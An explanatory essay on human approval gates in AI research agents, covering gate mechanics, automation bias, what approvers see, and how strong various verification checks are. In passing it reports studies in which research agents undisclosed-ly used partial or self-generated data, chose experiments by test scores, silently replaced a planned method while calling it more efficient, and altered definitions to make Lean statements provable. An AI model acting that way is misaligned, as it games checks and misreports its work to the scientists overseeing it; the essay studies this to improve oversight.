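# Human approval of AI agents' scientific results: what the approver can verify, and what the agent learns from the answer

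## What an approval gate is and what it is for

An approval gate is a point in an automated workflow where the software stops until a person accepts, edits or rejects what it has proposed. Gates are common in AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out a series of steps with tools, such as running code or searching papers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found some form of run-time approval in 15 of them. In many of those products, the person approves a command or a change to a file. When an agent does scientific work, the person may instead be approving a claim about the world.

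Suppose a biologist gives an agent a gene-expression dataset covering several hundred tumours. The dataset records how active some 20,000 genes were in each tumour and how long the patient lived after diagnosis. The agent cleans the data, compares the survival of patients with high and low activity of each gene, and reports that high activity of one gene predicts earlier death. It presents a chart of the two survival curves, a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the gene had no bearing on survival) and a paragraph of interpretation. It then asks the biologist to accept the finding so that it can go into a draft paper. The agent's work is also recorded in a trace, which contains its steps, code, outputs and discarded attempts.

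### The pause and the answer

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, describes how an approval gate works. The agent proposes a step by producing a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Before the call runs, the software checks it against a policy written by the developer. The policy lists the tools that need review and can also depend on the arguments, for example by requiring review only for writes outside a certain folder. If the call needs review, the software saves the state of the workflow and waits for an answer, indefinitely if necessary, as LangChain explains in a companion page. A display shows the proposal to the person, though the amount of detail varies. Wang and colleagues found some products that ask for permission with no context and others that show every changed line of a file. Once the person answers,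 the workflow resumes with that answer as part of its input.

Developers fix the stopping points in advance because agents are poor at choosing them. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small model, a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged the agent to use it. The agent asked one question across ten research tasks. When told to ask before every action, it asked 92, and its score fell to 0.24, from 0.39 without the tool. An automatic message answered each question by telling the agent to carry on, so the drop reflects the effect of interruption and doesn't measure the value of a scientist's advice.

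LangChain's approval gate allows four answers, and each adds different text to the model's input. After an approval, the tool runs and the model receives its ordinary output, as it would without a gate. After an edit, the model receives the output plus a note that a human reviewer deliberately replaced the call and that it should not issue the original again. After a rejection, it receives an error, with the person's reason if they gave one. The fourth answer, "respond", lets the person answer in place of the tool. The model receives that comment as a successful result, so LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals.

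A plain yes gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. If the biologist simply approves the survival finding, the agent can't tell whether she reran the analysis or just liked how the curves looked. If she rejects it and writes that the tumours came from two hospitals with different measuring equipment, the agent has a specific problem to address.

When the software resumes after the pause, it restarts the whole block of code that contained the pause, so anything earlier in the block runs again. If that earlier code includes the survival analysis, and the analysis involves random sampling, the number passed on may differ slightly from the one the biologist accepted. LangChain also advises developers to re-read outside information after a long wait, because it may have changed. Any test of a call's arguments that decides whether the call needs approval also runs again on resuming. If the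 test now finds that no approval is needed, the call executes and the software ignores the person's answer, even a rejection.

By default, the approver's answer is kept only for the run in which it was given. LangChain saves each run's state under an identifier, and a new identifier starts with an empty state. To carry feedback into later projects, someone has to build agent memory, which is text or records stored outside the model that the software adds to the model's input in later work. The model itself doesn't change. Emami and colleagues mention two research agents that retain feedback: FreePhDLabor, which saves a scientist's corrections in such a memory, and EvoScientist, which learns a user's preferences across sessions. In the biologist's case, the memory might contain her remark about the two hospitals, or it might contain only a statement that the gene predicts survival and that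 a human accepted this. An agent that later retrieves only that statement can't tell how much the finding was checked before it was accepted.

### Actions, plans and results

At an *action gate*, the person approves or rejects a single step. The biologist might see a command to download clinical records from a hospital server, or to overwrite the cleaned data file. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific workflow platform that uses action gates. By default, the platform's agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need the user's confirmation before writing elsewhere in the home directory or submitting any workflow.

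A *plan gate* comes before the work starts. The biologist would see a proposed analysis that specifies which patients to include, what counts as survival, where to draw the line between high and low activity, and how to correct for testing 20,000 genes. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives an example from a self-driving laboratory, where an agent runs experiments on an instrument. A single card shows the operator the samples the agent may touch, the objective, the injection budget and the method. Once the operator clicks Approve, the software checks each later submission against those limits without asking for approval again.

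At a *result gate*, the work is done and the person decides about the finding, as the biologist does. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing manuscripts, places gates on evidence and claims, among other things. It also lists conditions under which nothing may pass, such as an unsupported number or a plot that nobody can trace to its source.

The kind of gate a system has matters, because a workflow can have many gates and still leave its findings unreviewed. DragonHPC's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval*, a worked example for a supercomputing toolkit, has four agents estimate π by random sampling. A human operator must approve the experimental plan and then the launch of the simulations, but the agents that analyse the results and write the report run unattended. With the same arrangement for the tumour data, the biologist would approve the plan and the computing time, but she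 would not review the claim about the gene before it went into the report. Of 19 research agents that Emami and colleagues classify, seven have the reverse arrangement and take human feedback mainly at the end, as one overall judgement on the finished output.

### What people want from a gate

An approval gate can prevent harm, steer the research, check whether a finding is true, or settle who is responsible for it. Discussions of "keeping a human in the loop" tend to conflate these purposes, but a gate can easily serve one without serving the others.

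One purpose of an approval gate is to prevent harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by how reversible they are. Searches, reading and calculations proceed without a gate. For recoverable actions, such as changing a file, the agent goes ahead and notifies the user, who can undo the change. Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as deleting data or publishing something, wait for explicit approval. This scheme is reasonable for preventing damage, since a calculation deletes nothing, but it leaves calculations unchecked, and those are where a survival analysis goes wrong.

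Steering is different because the user has authority over what the agent should study. If the biologist would rather study relapse than death, the agent should study relapse. Wang and colleagues base their case for human approval on this kind of authority. They argue that only the user can say whether an action matches what the user wants, and that a prompt is usually too vague for a second model to work it out. This is a strong argument for security, which is their subject, although even there a user can want the right thing and misread the command. It doesn't apply to whether a result is true, because whether the gene predicts survival doesn't depend on what the biologist wants. At a result gate she is one more fallible judge of the evidence, and the display may show her only a small part of it.

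An approver can take responsibility for a result without checking it. *A-SAW* (2026) describes a workflow in which agents draft documents about software architecture. Each document names the agent as its source until a human expert has reviewed it. After that it carries the practitioner's name, and "signing is what transfers responsibility". *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises a related problem in diagnosis, where clinicians keep the authority and accountability but may become less able over the years to catch the system's errors. The same paper holds that the law has not settled how to divide responsibility between the human and the system when a patient is harmed, so a signature may not establish who is responsible.

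If the biologist signs after half a minute, her colleagues know whom to hold responsible but have learned almost nothing about the gene. They would learn much more about it if an independent laboratory repeated the analysis on other patients, though this would not change who is responsible for the paper.

### Accepting and verifying

Accepting a finding means letting it go forward, while verifying it means carrying out a check that could have shown it to be wrong. Reading the agent's paragraph and finding it plausible is a weak check at best, because a well-written paragraph about a false finding would read much the same. Testing the gene in a second group of patients is verification, since the association might fail to appear. It is also an *external check*, one whose outcome does not depend on the agent's own judgment, so asking the agent whether it is sure does not count. Other external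 checks include rerunning the code and taking a laboratory measurement. Mathematicians can use a proof checker, a program that tests every step of an argument once someone has rewritten it in a language such as Lean (this rewriting is called *formalisation*).

Two numbers describe how a reviewer behaves at a gate. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. The *approval rate* is the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that the reviewer accepts. Approval rates are much easier to collect, because a log of clicks is enough, and it is tempting to read them as a sign of how careful people are. They can't bear that weight. Say an agent submits 100 findings, 20 of them wrong, and the biologist approves 95. She rejected five. If all five were wrong, her detection rate is 25%; if all five were sound, it is zero. In general, where a share *e* of the proposals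 is wrong and the reviewer approves a share *a*,

detection rate ≤ (1 − *a*) / *e*

with a ceiling of 1. Had only five of the hundred findings been wrong, the same 95% approval would have been compatible with catching every error. An approval rate therefore means little until someone knows the error rate, and learning the error rate takes verification.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that designers track approvals and consider removing the gate for any type of action that users always approve. That may be fine for reading a file, but for findings it would remove the gate for reviewers who never check, since they approve everything.

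### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Psychologists first studied it in pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the work back to a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist responded to an engine fire by advising pilots to shut down the wrong engine. 75% of them did, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. A 1998 paper by Mosier's group split the bias into two errors. A *commission error* is following wrong output, as when the biologist accepts the agent's statement that the gene's effect holds after adjusting for age, even though the table beside the text shows that it doesn't. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the agent never mentions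 the two hospitals and the biologist, who could see them in the sample labels, doesn't think of them either.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students flying a simplified simulator. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and its users missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. On six other events it gave a wrong instruction, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them. They had been told that the gauges on the same screen were always accurate and that the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Believing that a system makes mistakes evidently isn't enough to make people look for them. The students with the aid still did better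 overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. It persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

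Approvers should aim for *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this requires trust that matches the system's actual reliability. More suspicion alone isn't enough, because people also reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment. A biologist who turned down every finding would catch every error but get no use from the agent. The gains from relying on a good system can be large. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns clinicians about prescriptions, participants made both kinds of error, yet correct warnings substantially reduced prescribing mistakes.

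Not every wrong acceptance is automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only where the person had access to evidence against the system's output. They call the bias weak if the person didn't consult that evidence and strong if the person saw it and deferred anyway. They exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Skitka's students had such evidence, an accurate gauge in plain view. The biologist has a chart, a p-value and a paragraph, all produced by the agent. If nothing on her screen contradicts the finding, wrongly accepting it isn't automation bias, and urging her to be more vigilant won't help. Her mistake is harder to classify if the contrary evidence is several thousand lines down in the trace.

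## What research systems show the person who approves

What the software displays determines how hard it is for the biologist to find the contrary evidence. Research systems differ widely in what they show, partly because they pause for different reasons. Several pause so that a scientist can choose what to do next, and they show the information needed for that choice. A scientist who wants to know whether the last result is true usually has to search for the evidence.

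### Choosing the next round

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses datasets in rounds. In each round, a director agent tests one hypothesis by sending requests to other agents, which write code, run analyses and search the web. The usual limit was 10 requests per round in some studies and 25 in others. At the end of the round, the software writes a report, merges it into a running memory of findings and returns control to the scientist. Another agent proposes hypotheses for the next round, each with a justification and an analysis plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, send it back with written feedback or replace it with their own. They can also add general guidance, such as avoiding causal language.

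This is a plan gate, because the scientist reads the last report to pick the next hypothesis, and none of the four answers lets them accept or reject that report. Its findings are already in the memory that later rounds use. A scientist who spots a mistake can restore an earlier state of the project and continue from there.

The round report is also based on short summaries, which are all that the agent running the analyses returns to the director. The full record is on disk, where the software saves the state of the workflow at every request and keeps a version history of the code, data and figures, labelled by round and request. Nobody could read all of it at every stop, so the interface includes a separate *audit agent* that answers questions about the record, such as which script produced a number. At the gate, the audit agent can read files but can't rerun the research. Queen and colleagues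 used a second version, which can run code, to reproduce results after the main runs were over.

Their genomics study contains the kind of error such a gate can miss. An expert in human genetics steered the agent through 12 rounds of work on genes linked to autoimmune disease. In Round 3 the agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose by duplication from a common ancestor. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. A later audit found the error, which had compromised the round's conclusion. Any geneticist who read the grouping rule would object to it, but someone who read a summary that mentioned only a comparison of paralogs would have no reason to look the rule up.

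The gate worked better in their economics study. The agent kept drifting towards causal claims in an analysis of home insurance that was meant to be descriptive, and the economist corrected it between rounds. The wording of a report reveals a causal claim, but a bad definition may be visible only in the code. Two anecdotes from one research group can't show how often approvers miss either kind of error, but they do suggest that a scientist's expertise helps most with errors that are visible in the report. The geneticist also had to look beyond the reported significance levels, because the agent tended to run large numbers of tests and emphasise the ones that passed strict filters.

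### When the software decides whether to pause

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, object to systems that run for hours before anyone can redirect them. Their own system, Deep Research, works in cycles that take minutes. At a pause, the user sees the current working hypothesis and a list of proposed tasks, such as a literature search restricted to clinical trials or a particular analysis of a named dataset. The user can answer in four ways:

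- approve the plan;
- accept the hypothesis but change the tasks, for instance by removing one;
- supply additional datasets;
- revise the research objectives completely.

A user who thinks an analysis was wrong can say so only by changing the tasks or objectives.

The system carries a summary of the objective, hypothesis, discoveries, methods and datasets from one cycle to the next. Weidener and colleagues prefer this to the full conversation, where failed attempts and tangents make the important points hard to find. The summary is a sensible way to keep a model focused, but a person checking a result may need the failed attempts. If the agent tried 20 ways of dividing the tumour patients into groups and reported the one that gave a small p-value, the biologist needs to know about the other 19.

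In the system's semi-autonomous mode, another agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or pause, for up to five cycles by default. It should pause when results contradict each other, when the same evidence supports rival conclusions, when the next steps point in incompatible directions, or before a complex analysis that the user didn't request. Emami and colleagues' agent, which was given only general encouragement to ask questions, asked a single question in ten tasks. The conditions here are much more specific, so this agent may well pause more often.

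Still, an error that agrees with everything else in the project produces no contradiction. It may instead reach the user under another condition on the list, that the hypothesis has become well supported and stable. The user would then see the false finding when the system presents it as settled. In the fully autonomous mode, the system never pauses and can run for 20 cycles by default.

Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the agent that analyses data. It correctly answered 48.8% of the open-ended questions on BixBench, a set of realistic problems in computational biology, which was better than the existing systems they compared it with. A user's own questions may be easier or harder, but getting about half of these wrong is good reason to check the agent's results before approving them. The benchmark doesn't measure how well users judge those results. The final document makes checking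 easier because it links each substantive claim to the literature or analysis behind it and lists the tasks that produced each discovery.

### Editing the agent's files

*The Denario project* (2025) describes Denario, a set of modules that generate an idea, check it against the literature, plan the research, and draft and review a paper. The user can run one module at a time or all of them in sequence. A complete paper takes about 30 minutes and costs about $4. According to Emami and colleagues, the user can read each module's inputs and outputs in Markdown, a plain-text format, and edit them before the work resumes.

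The biologist could open the file containing the analysis plan, add a line requiring a separate analysis for each hospital, and let the next module start from her version. This is more flexible than any menu of answers, but it also demands more of her, because nothing in an ordinary text file marks the line that needs changing. Leaving a file unedited is as uninformative as a plain yes. A careful check of the finished paper could also easily take longer than the half hour Denario took to produce it. The developers describe its exploration of ideas as rapid but more superficial.

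### Ranked hypotheses and laboratory tests

Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on the company's Gemini models, generates hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) gives the procedure in pseudocode. The scientist states a research goal, and the software turns it into a plan. Agents generate hypotheses, which the software compares two at a time in a tournament. After each comparison, it updates both hypotheses' ratings using Elo, a chess rating system in which beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points. The main loop ends when the number of ideas or comparisons reaches a limit, and the scientist then receives a final report.

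Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also ranks hypotheses by comparing pairs. *FlowSearch* (2025) says that its judge agent uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each hypothesis *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and sets

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

If the judge prefers one hypothesis to another three times out of four, the model assigns the first hypothesis three times the strength of the second. Multiplying every strength by ten would not change any of the probabilities, so no point on the scale corresponds to "probably true". Elo ratings have the same limitation, since only the differences between them matter. A scientist who looks at the top of either list sees which candidate did best against the others, but all of them could be false.

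Emami and colleagues write that Co-Scientist's users can steer it between rounds, while Weidener and colleagues complain that users can't steer it in conversation while it runs. Both accounts can be right if users have to wait for a round to finish. Emami and colleagues also place Robin among the systems with review gates between phases of the work.

Unlike the others, these two systems produce hypotheses that are then tested in a laboratory, where they can fail. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) reports that its system proposed ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The idea was that the drug would help a layer of cells in the retina engulf and clear material. *FlowSearch* adds that people carried out the laboratory experiments and finalised the manuscript. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the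 outcome as a validated discovery and reports that laboratory tests also confirmed a Co-Scientist proposal to use an existing drug against acute myeloid leukaemia.

An experiment of this kind is a far stronger external check than a scientist's opinion of a ranked list, but an effect on retinal cells doesn't establish that the drug helps patients. Also, in Robin, an agent called Finch analyses the experimental data, so the people who did the bench work depend on its interpretation unless they analyse the data themselves.

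### Steering an experiment while it runs

Some experiments move too quickly for a scientist to approve each measurement. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-ray beams, in which one scientist directed a team of agents for more than 50 active hours in total. One agent operated the instrument and another analysed the X-ray patterns. A third chose where to measure next, using a statistical model that estimates the signal at each unmeasured point and the uncertainty of that estimate. A fourth kept live maps of the results.

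The agents' standing instructions include approval requirements, but the scientist exercises much of the control through conversation. The scientist sets the objective in ordinary language, is not limited to a fixed list of answers, and can write directly to an individual agent to inspect its code or ask for a change. During the sessions, the team went from looking for the strongest signal to looking for the boundary of a region in the sample.

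The maps don't show the messages between agents, where many of the choices are made, so the system keeps complete transcripts. An audit agent later works out who proposed, decided and corrected what. For each correction, it looks for the wrong claim, the message where the problem was first noticed and the message reporting the repair. It accepts a link between messages only if two of three model-based verifiers agree on it.

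By this method, 59–68% of error corrections in the three sessions involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions incorporated another participant's input. "Participant" includes the agents, so neither figure is the share of errors that the scientist caught. The transcripts can't be used to calculate a detection rate either, because an error that nobody noticed leaves no correction to count. They are useful because they record who made a decision and why. Luthra and colleagues cite earlier work on atomic force microscopes in which researchers could not fully recover the reasons for decisions from the instrument's records.

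The six designs compare as follows.

| System | Where a person comes in | What the person sees | What the person can do | What takes further digging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | Between rounds | Round report, memory, proposed hypotheses | Accept, edit, send back or replace a hypothesis | Definitions and choices in the code |
| Deep Research | When an agent decides to pause | Working hypothesis and task list | Approve, change tasks, add data, change objectives | Failed attempts left out of the summary |
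| Denario | Between modules | Text files | Edit anything, or nothing | Which line needs editing |
| Co-Scientist | Between rounds and at the end | Report on the hypotheses | Redirect the search, or test a hypothesis | Whether the best-rated idea is true |
| Robin | Between phases and in the laboratory | Ranked hypotheses, laboratory data | Give feedback, run experiments | Whether the agent analysed the data correctly |
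| X-ray teams | During the experiment | Live maps and messages | Write any instruction | Exchanges between agents |

### What outsiders can inspect

The person who ran one of these systems can at least search the files on their own machine, but referees and other laboratories have only what the developers published. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much developers publish.

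They searched several databases of papers for work on research agents from 2023 to June 2026. The search returned 144 records, or 125 without duplicates. They screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 35 works. Many of the 90 they excluded, such as papers on autonomous driving, had only matched a keyword. Of the 26 works they coded in detail from the full text, 24 were systems that someone could run, and the other two were a study and a position paper. Denario is the only one of the six systems in the table above that is among these 24.

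Developers had released the code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%) and the prompts for 17 (71%). They had released execution traces or random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat them, for only nine (38%). Denario's developers, for example, had released code and prompts but no seeds or traces. For nine systems (38%), developers reported a method for checking whether the system's ideas were new, and for 16 (67%), they disclosed how they selected the results they reported.

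An outsider who has the code but no trace can run the system again, but the new run may take a different path. If the biologist published her survival finding with the agent's code, a referee could have the agent analyse the tumours again, but couldn't see how many analyses it had tried before it reported the published one.

The two figures of 38% don't deserve equal confidence. One person coded all the systems, and a second coder independently labelled ten of them. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials, but on only 60% for novelty checks and for the selection of results, and 50% for the level of autonomy. Because the second coder read only the abstracts, even the 90% agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, not that the first coder read the full papers correctly. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the less reliable rates as indications of direction. They also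 didn't test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems that an outsider could rerun may be well below 83%.

The survey mainly covers agents for AI and machine-learning research, where an outsider can in principle repeat the work on a computer. Five of the 24 systems come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and materials science, and only one of those five had released seeds or traces. A sample of five is too small to support any conclusion about agents in laboratory science, and even in the full sample each system accounts for about four percentage points.

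### What "human in the loop" leaves unsaid

The survey counts 21 of the 24 systems (88%) as having at least one point at which a human takes part, but supplying a research topic, a code template or a paper to build on is enough to count. The survey's full table lists approval at individual steps for only nine of the 24 systems. In the other 12 with any human involvement, people only provide the starting material.

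Ding and colleagues rightly complain that developers often offer "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the human verifies, what information the human sees, or how anyone tracks the human's accuracy. Zochi, a system that *FlowSearch* describes, involves people before major computations and again to polish the finished paper's figures, citations and formatting. Its developers could say it has a human in the loop, but neither step requires anyone to check the finding.

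The better-documented systems address part of the complaint. Queen and colleagues say exactly what a scientist sees between rounds and which answers are available. This doesn't establish what the scientist has verified, because someone can choose a good next hypothesis without having tested the last result. Similarly, a colleague would learn very little from a note that the biologist had "reviewed the analysis", but would know where to start checking if she wrote that she had compared the text with the table of adjusted results and had not looked at the code or the sample labels.

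Ding and colleagues end by proposing a reporting checklist for papers about research agents. On human involvement, it requires at least a list of the points at which people enter the process. Developers could meet that requirement without stating what anyone checked at those points.

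## What an approval can establish, and what stays out of sight

A record of what someone checked is useful only if the reader knows how much that check can show. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check from strongest to weakest, using two criteria. A check is *sound* if passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and it resists gaming if an agent can't pass it without getting the claim right. They hold that soundness and resistance to gaming rise together, which allows a single ranking.

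| Tier | Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| II | Executable test | The code or prediction is right on the cases in the test |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | The sample or simulation behaved as reported |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | The sources exist and say what the text attributes to them |
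| V | Score from a trained model, or another proxy | The output resembles outputs that deserved high scores |
| VI | Judgment of a human expert | A knowledgeable person found no fault in what they saw |
| VII | Agreement between agents | Several models gave the same answer |
| VIII | The model's own opinion | The model rates the output highly |

Most research by language-model agents relies heavily on Tiers IV to VIII. The biologist's survival finding starts at Tier VIII, because everything on her screen comes from the agent. It reaches Tier VI if she reads the material critically, and Tier II if the gene also predicts survival in patients whose data the agent never had.

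The ranking applies to individual claims, and one paper may contain claims at several levels. If an agent runs a telescope, follow-up observations can confirm its choice of target, but nothing confirms its interpretation of the spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that credibility tends to carry over from the better-checked claim to the other. The biologist's coauthors would make this mistake if they took the news that someone had rerun the code as evidence that the gene makes tumours more aggressive.

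### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a proof checker only checks the proof of the statement in the file, which may differ from the statement the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can change a theorem's meaning without causing an error.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of which are open conjectures. It calls an unfaithful formal statement a *misformalisation*. Some misformalisations are errors in translating the original into Lean. Others occur because the original left out a condition that human readers would assume, or because the original was wrong. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations so far, at least 83% of which were translation errors.

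An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 unfaithful ones, and there may be more. Seven of the 14 were slightly different problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a prover could succeed without proving the real theorem.

Flawed statements are likely to make up more than three in a hundred of the successes, because a flawed statement is often easier to settle than the intended one. When the project's maintainers inspect what automated provers have proved or disproved across the collection, they mostly find misformalisations, so they examine any proof of an open conjecture by hand. The audited set contained no open conjectures, and half of it was textbook problems and supporting statements.

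The same thing happens without Lean. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave a Google DeepMind agent 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of the answers and found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 were valid answers to a misread or misstated question, often a trivial one. In one case, the database had accurately copied the problem from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it.

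Software faults are a smaller worry. The kernel, the core Lean program that checks proofs, could contain a bug. A proof could also rely on an extra axiom, or on a placeholder that Lean accepts for a missing step. *Formal Conjectures* allows only Lean's three standard axioms and no placeholders. It also uses separate tools to catch agents that alter the definitions around a statement to make it provable, so gaming is possible even at the top of the ranking.

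### Tests, measurements and citations

Code that passes a test has produced the right output for that test's inputs, but the test may check the wrong thing. An agent that lets test answers leak into its training data can get the same benchmark score as one that solved the problem properly. An equation that predicts new measurements may be one of many that predict them equally well. If a referee reran the biologist's code, the p-value might match to the last digit, because the rerun would pool the two hospitals' data the same way.

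A physical measurement doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent writes, but an instrument can detect only some of the ways a claim might be false. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified what it made. An experiment may also test whether something happened without testing the agent's explanation of why.

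A program that checks only whether references exist would pass a citation that misrepresents a real source. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a short 1980 letter stating that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs. More than 1,700 works have cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients, although much opioid addiction develops at home.

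Reviewers often don't check whether a citation supports its claim. The 12 whom Fang and colleagues interviewed checked citations selectively and gave the task low priority. The researchers also read the reviewer guidelines of six conferences on artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction, and none explained how to do this check. Even a source that supports the claim may be wrong or inconclusive. A doctor can check every reference in an agent's prediction about a clinical trial, but nobody can compare the prediction with the outcome until the trial has run.

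### Where expert judgment belongs

Ding and colleagues rank expert judgment sixth, below a score from a trained model. They reason that an agent can mislead a person but can't use good writing to get a wrong proof past a proof checker. Research on automation bias gives this some support. But ranking checks by independence undervalues experts on questions that stronger checks can't answer. For example, a proof checker doesn't distinguish trivial theorems from important ones. Feng and colleagues argue that only expert mathematicians can accurately judge a solution's significance, even where a formal verifier can establish that it is correct. Their own experts thought that none of the agent's five apparently new solutions deserved a research paper, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises.

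Ding and colleagues say they rank checks by their independence, not by a field's prestige or difficulty. That is fair, but it means nobody should use the ranking to decide who approves what. Someone has to judge whether a formal statement means what its author intended, or whether a gene's effect is large enough to matter to patients. The checks in Tiers I to III don't settle those questions, so an expert may be the best check available.

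The middle of the ranking is also doubtful by the survey's own criteria. Ding and colleagues concede that agents can game a trained scorer and that its accuracy may drop without warning on unfamiliar material, yet they rank it above a human expert. Checking a citation, which the survey places in Tier IV, often takes an expert too, because the checker has to understand the source well enough to judge whether it supports the claim.

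### What a finished paper leaves out

An expert can judge only what they are shown. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied what two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, omit from their papers. The agents had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, which the researchers invented so that the agents couldn't have met it in training.

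In one experiment, researchers secretly made a known share of the test labels wrong. With 30% of the labels wrong, even a perfect classifier should score about 70%, so a higher score suggests an irregularity. One run of Agent Laboratory reported 71%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, the agent generated its own dataset, which it justified in the logs as a way to work faster. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed what the agent had done.

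Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. They took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and had the systems choose again. Researchers are supposed to hold test data back until the end, so the change should have made no difference. Both systems favoured candidates with high test scores, even when their other results were weak. A reader of the finished paper would see a good score but not how the agent had chosen the experiment.

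The researchers then asked a language model to detect such problems. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. A human expert might do better with the paper alone, but even an expert can't recover an analysis that the paper never mentions.

Errors inside the code are just as hard to see. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had agents attempt four machine-learning papers, and three of the attempts failed. In one of these, the plan was to combine two published methods. When training stalled after 1% of its steps, the agent rewrote the program to use a simpler, more familiar method, and described the change as more efficient and in line with current research. A scientist who had approved the plan would have approved an experiment that the agent didn't run. If the agent then wrote the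 methods section from the plan, the paper would convincingly describe the wrong experiment.

### Twenty tests and one finding

Discarded analyses also change what a p-value means. Suppose that a gene has no bearing on survival, and that an agent tests it in *m* independent ways, counting any p-value below 0.05 as significant. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^*m*

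When there is no real effect, a single test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent reports only the test that succeeded, the paper looks the same whether the agent ran one test or 20.

The two papers don't provide equally good evidence, though. Suppose a single planned test would detect a real effect 80% of the time. A significant result at the 0.05 level is then 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't. An agent that runs 20 tests will get at least one significant result 64% of the time even when there is no effect. Since no probability can exceed 1, the agent's reporting at least one is at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, times as likely if the effect is real.

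If the biologist's agent tried 20 ways of grouping the same patients, the tests wouldn't be independent, so the chance of a false positive would normally be below the 64% for 20 independent tests, though still above 5%. Excluding patients creates the same problem. Each rule the agent tries for dropping unusual cases gives it another chance at a significant result, and the final sample size doesn't show how many rules it tried.

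The simplest correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. The biologist could apply this herself, but only after counting the tests in the trace.

### Whether someone has already published it

A result can be correct without being new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Harmonic's Aristotle, formalised them in Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of the problems, Problem 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which checking the proof could not have revealed.

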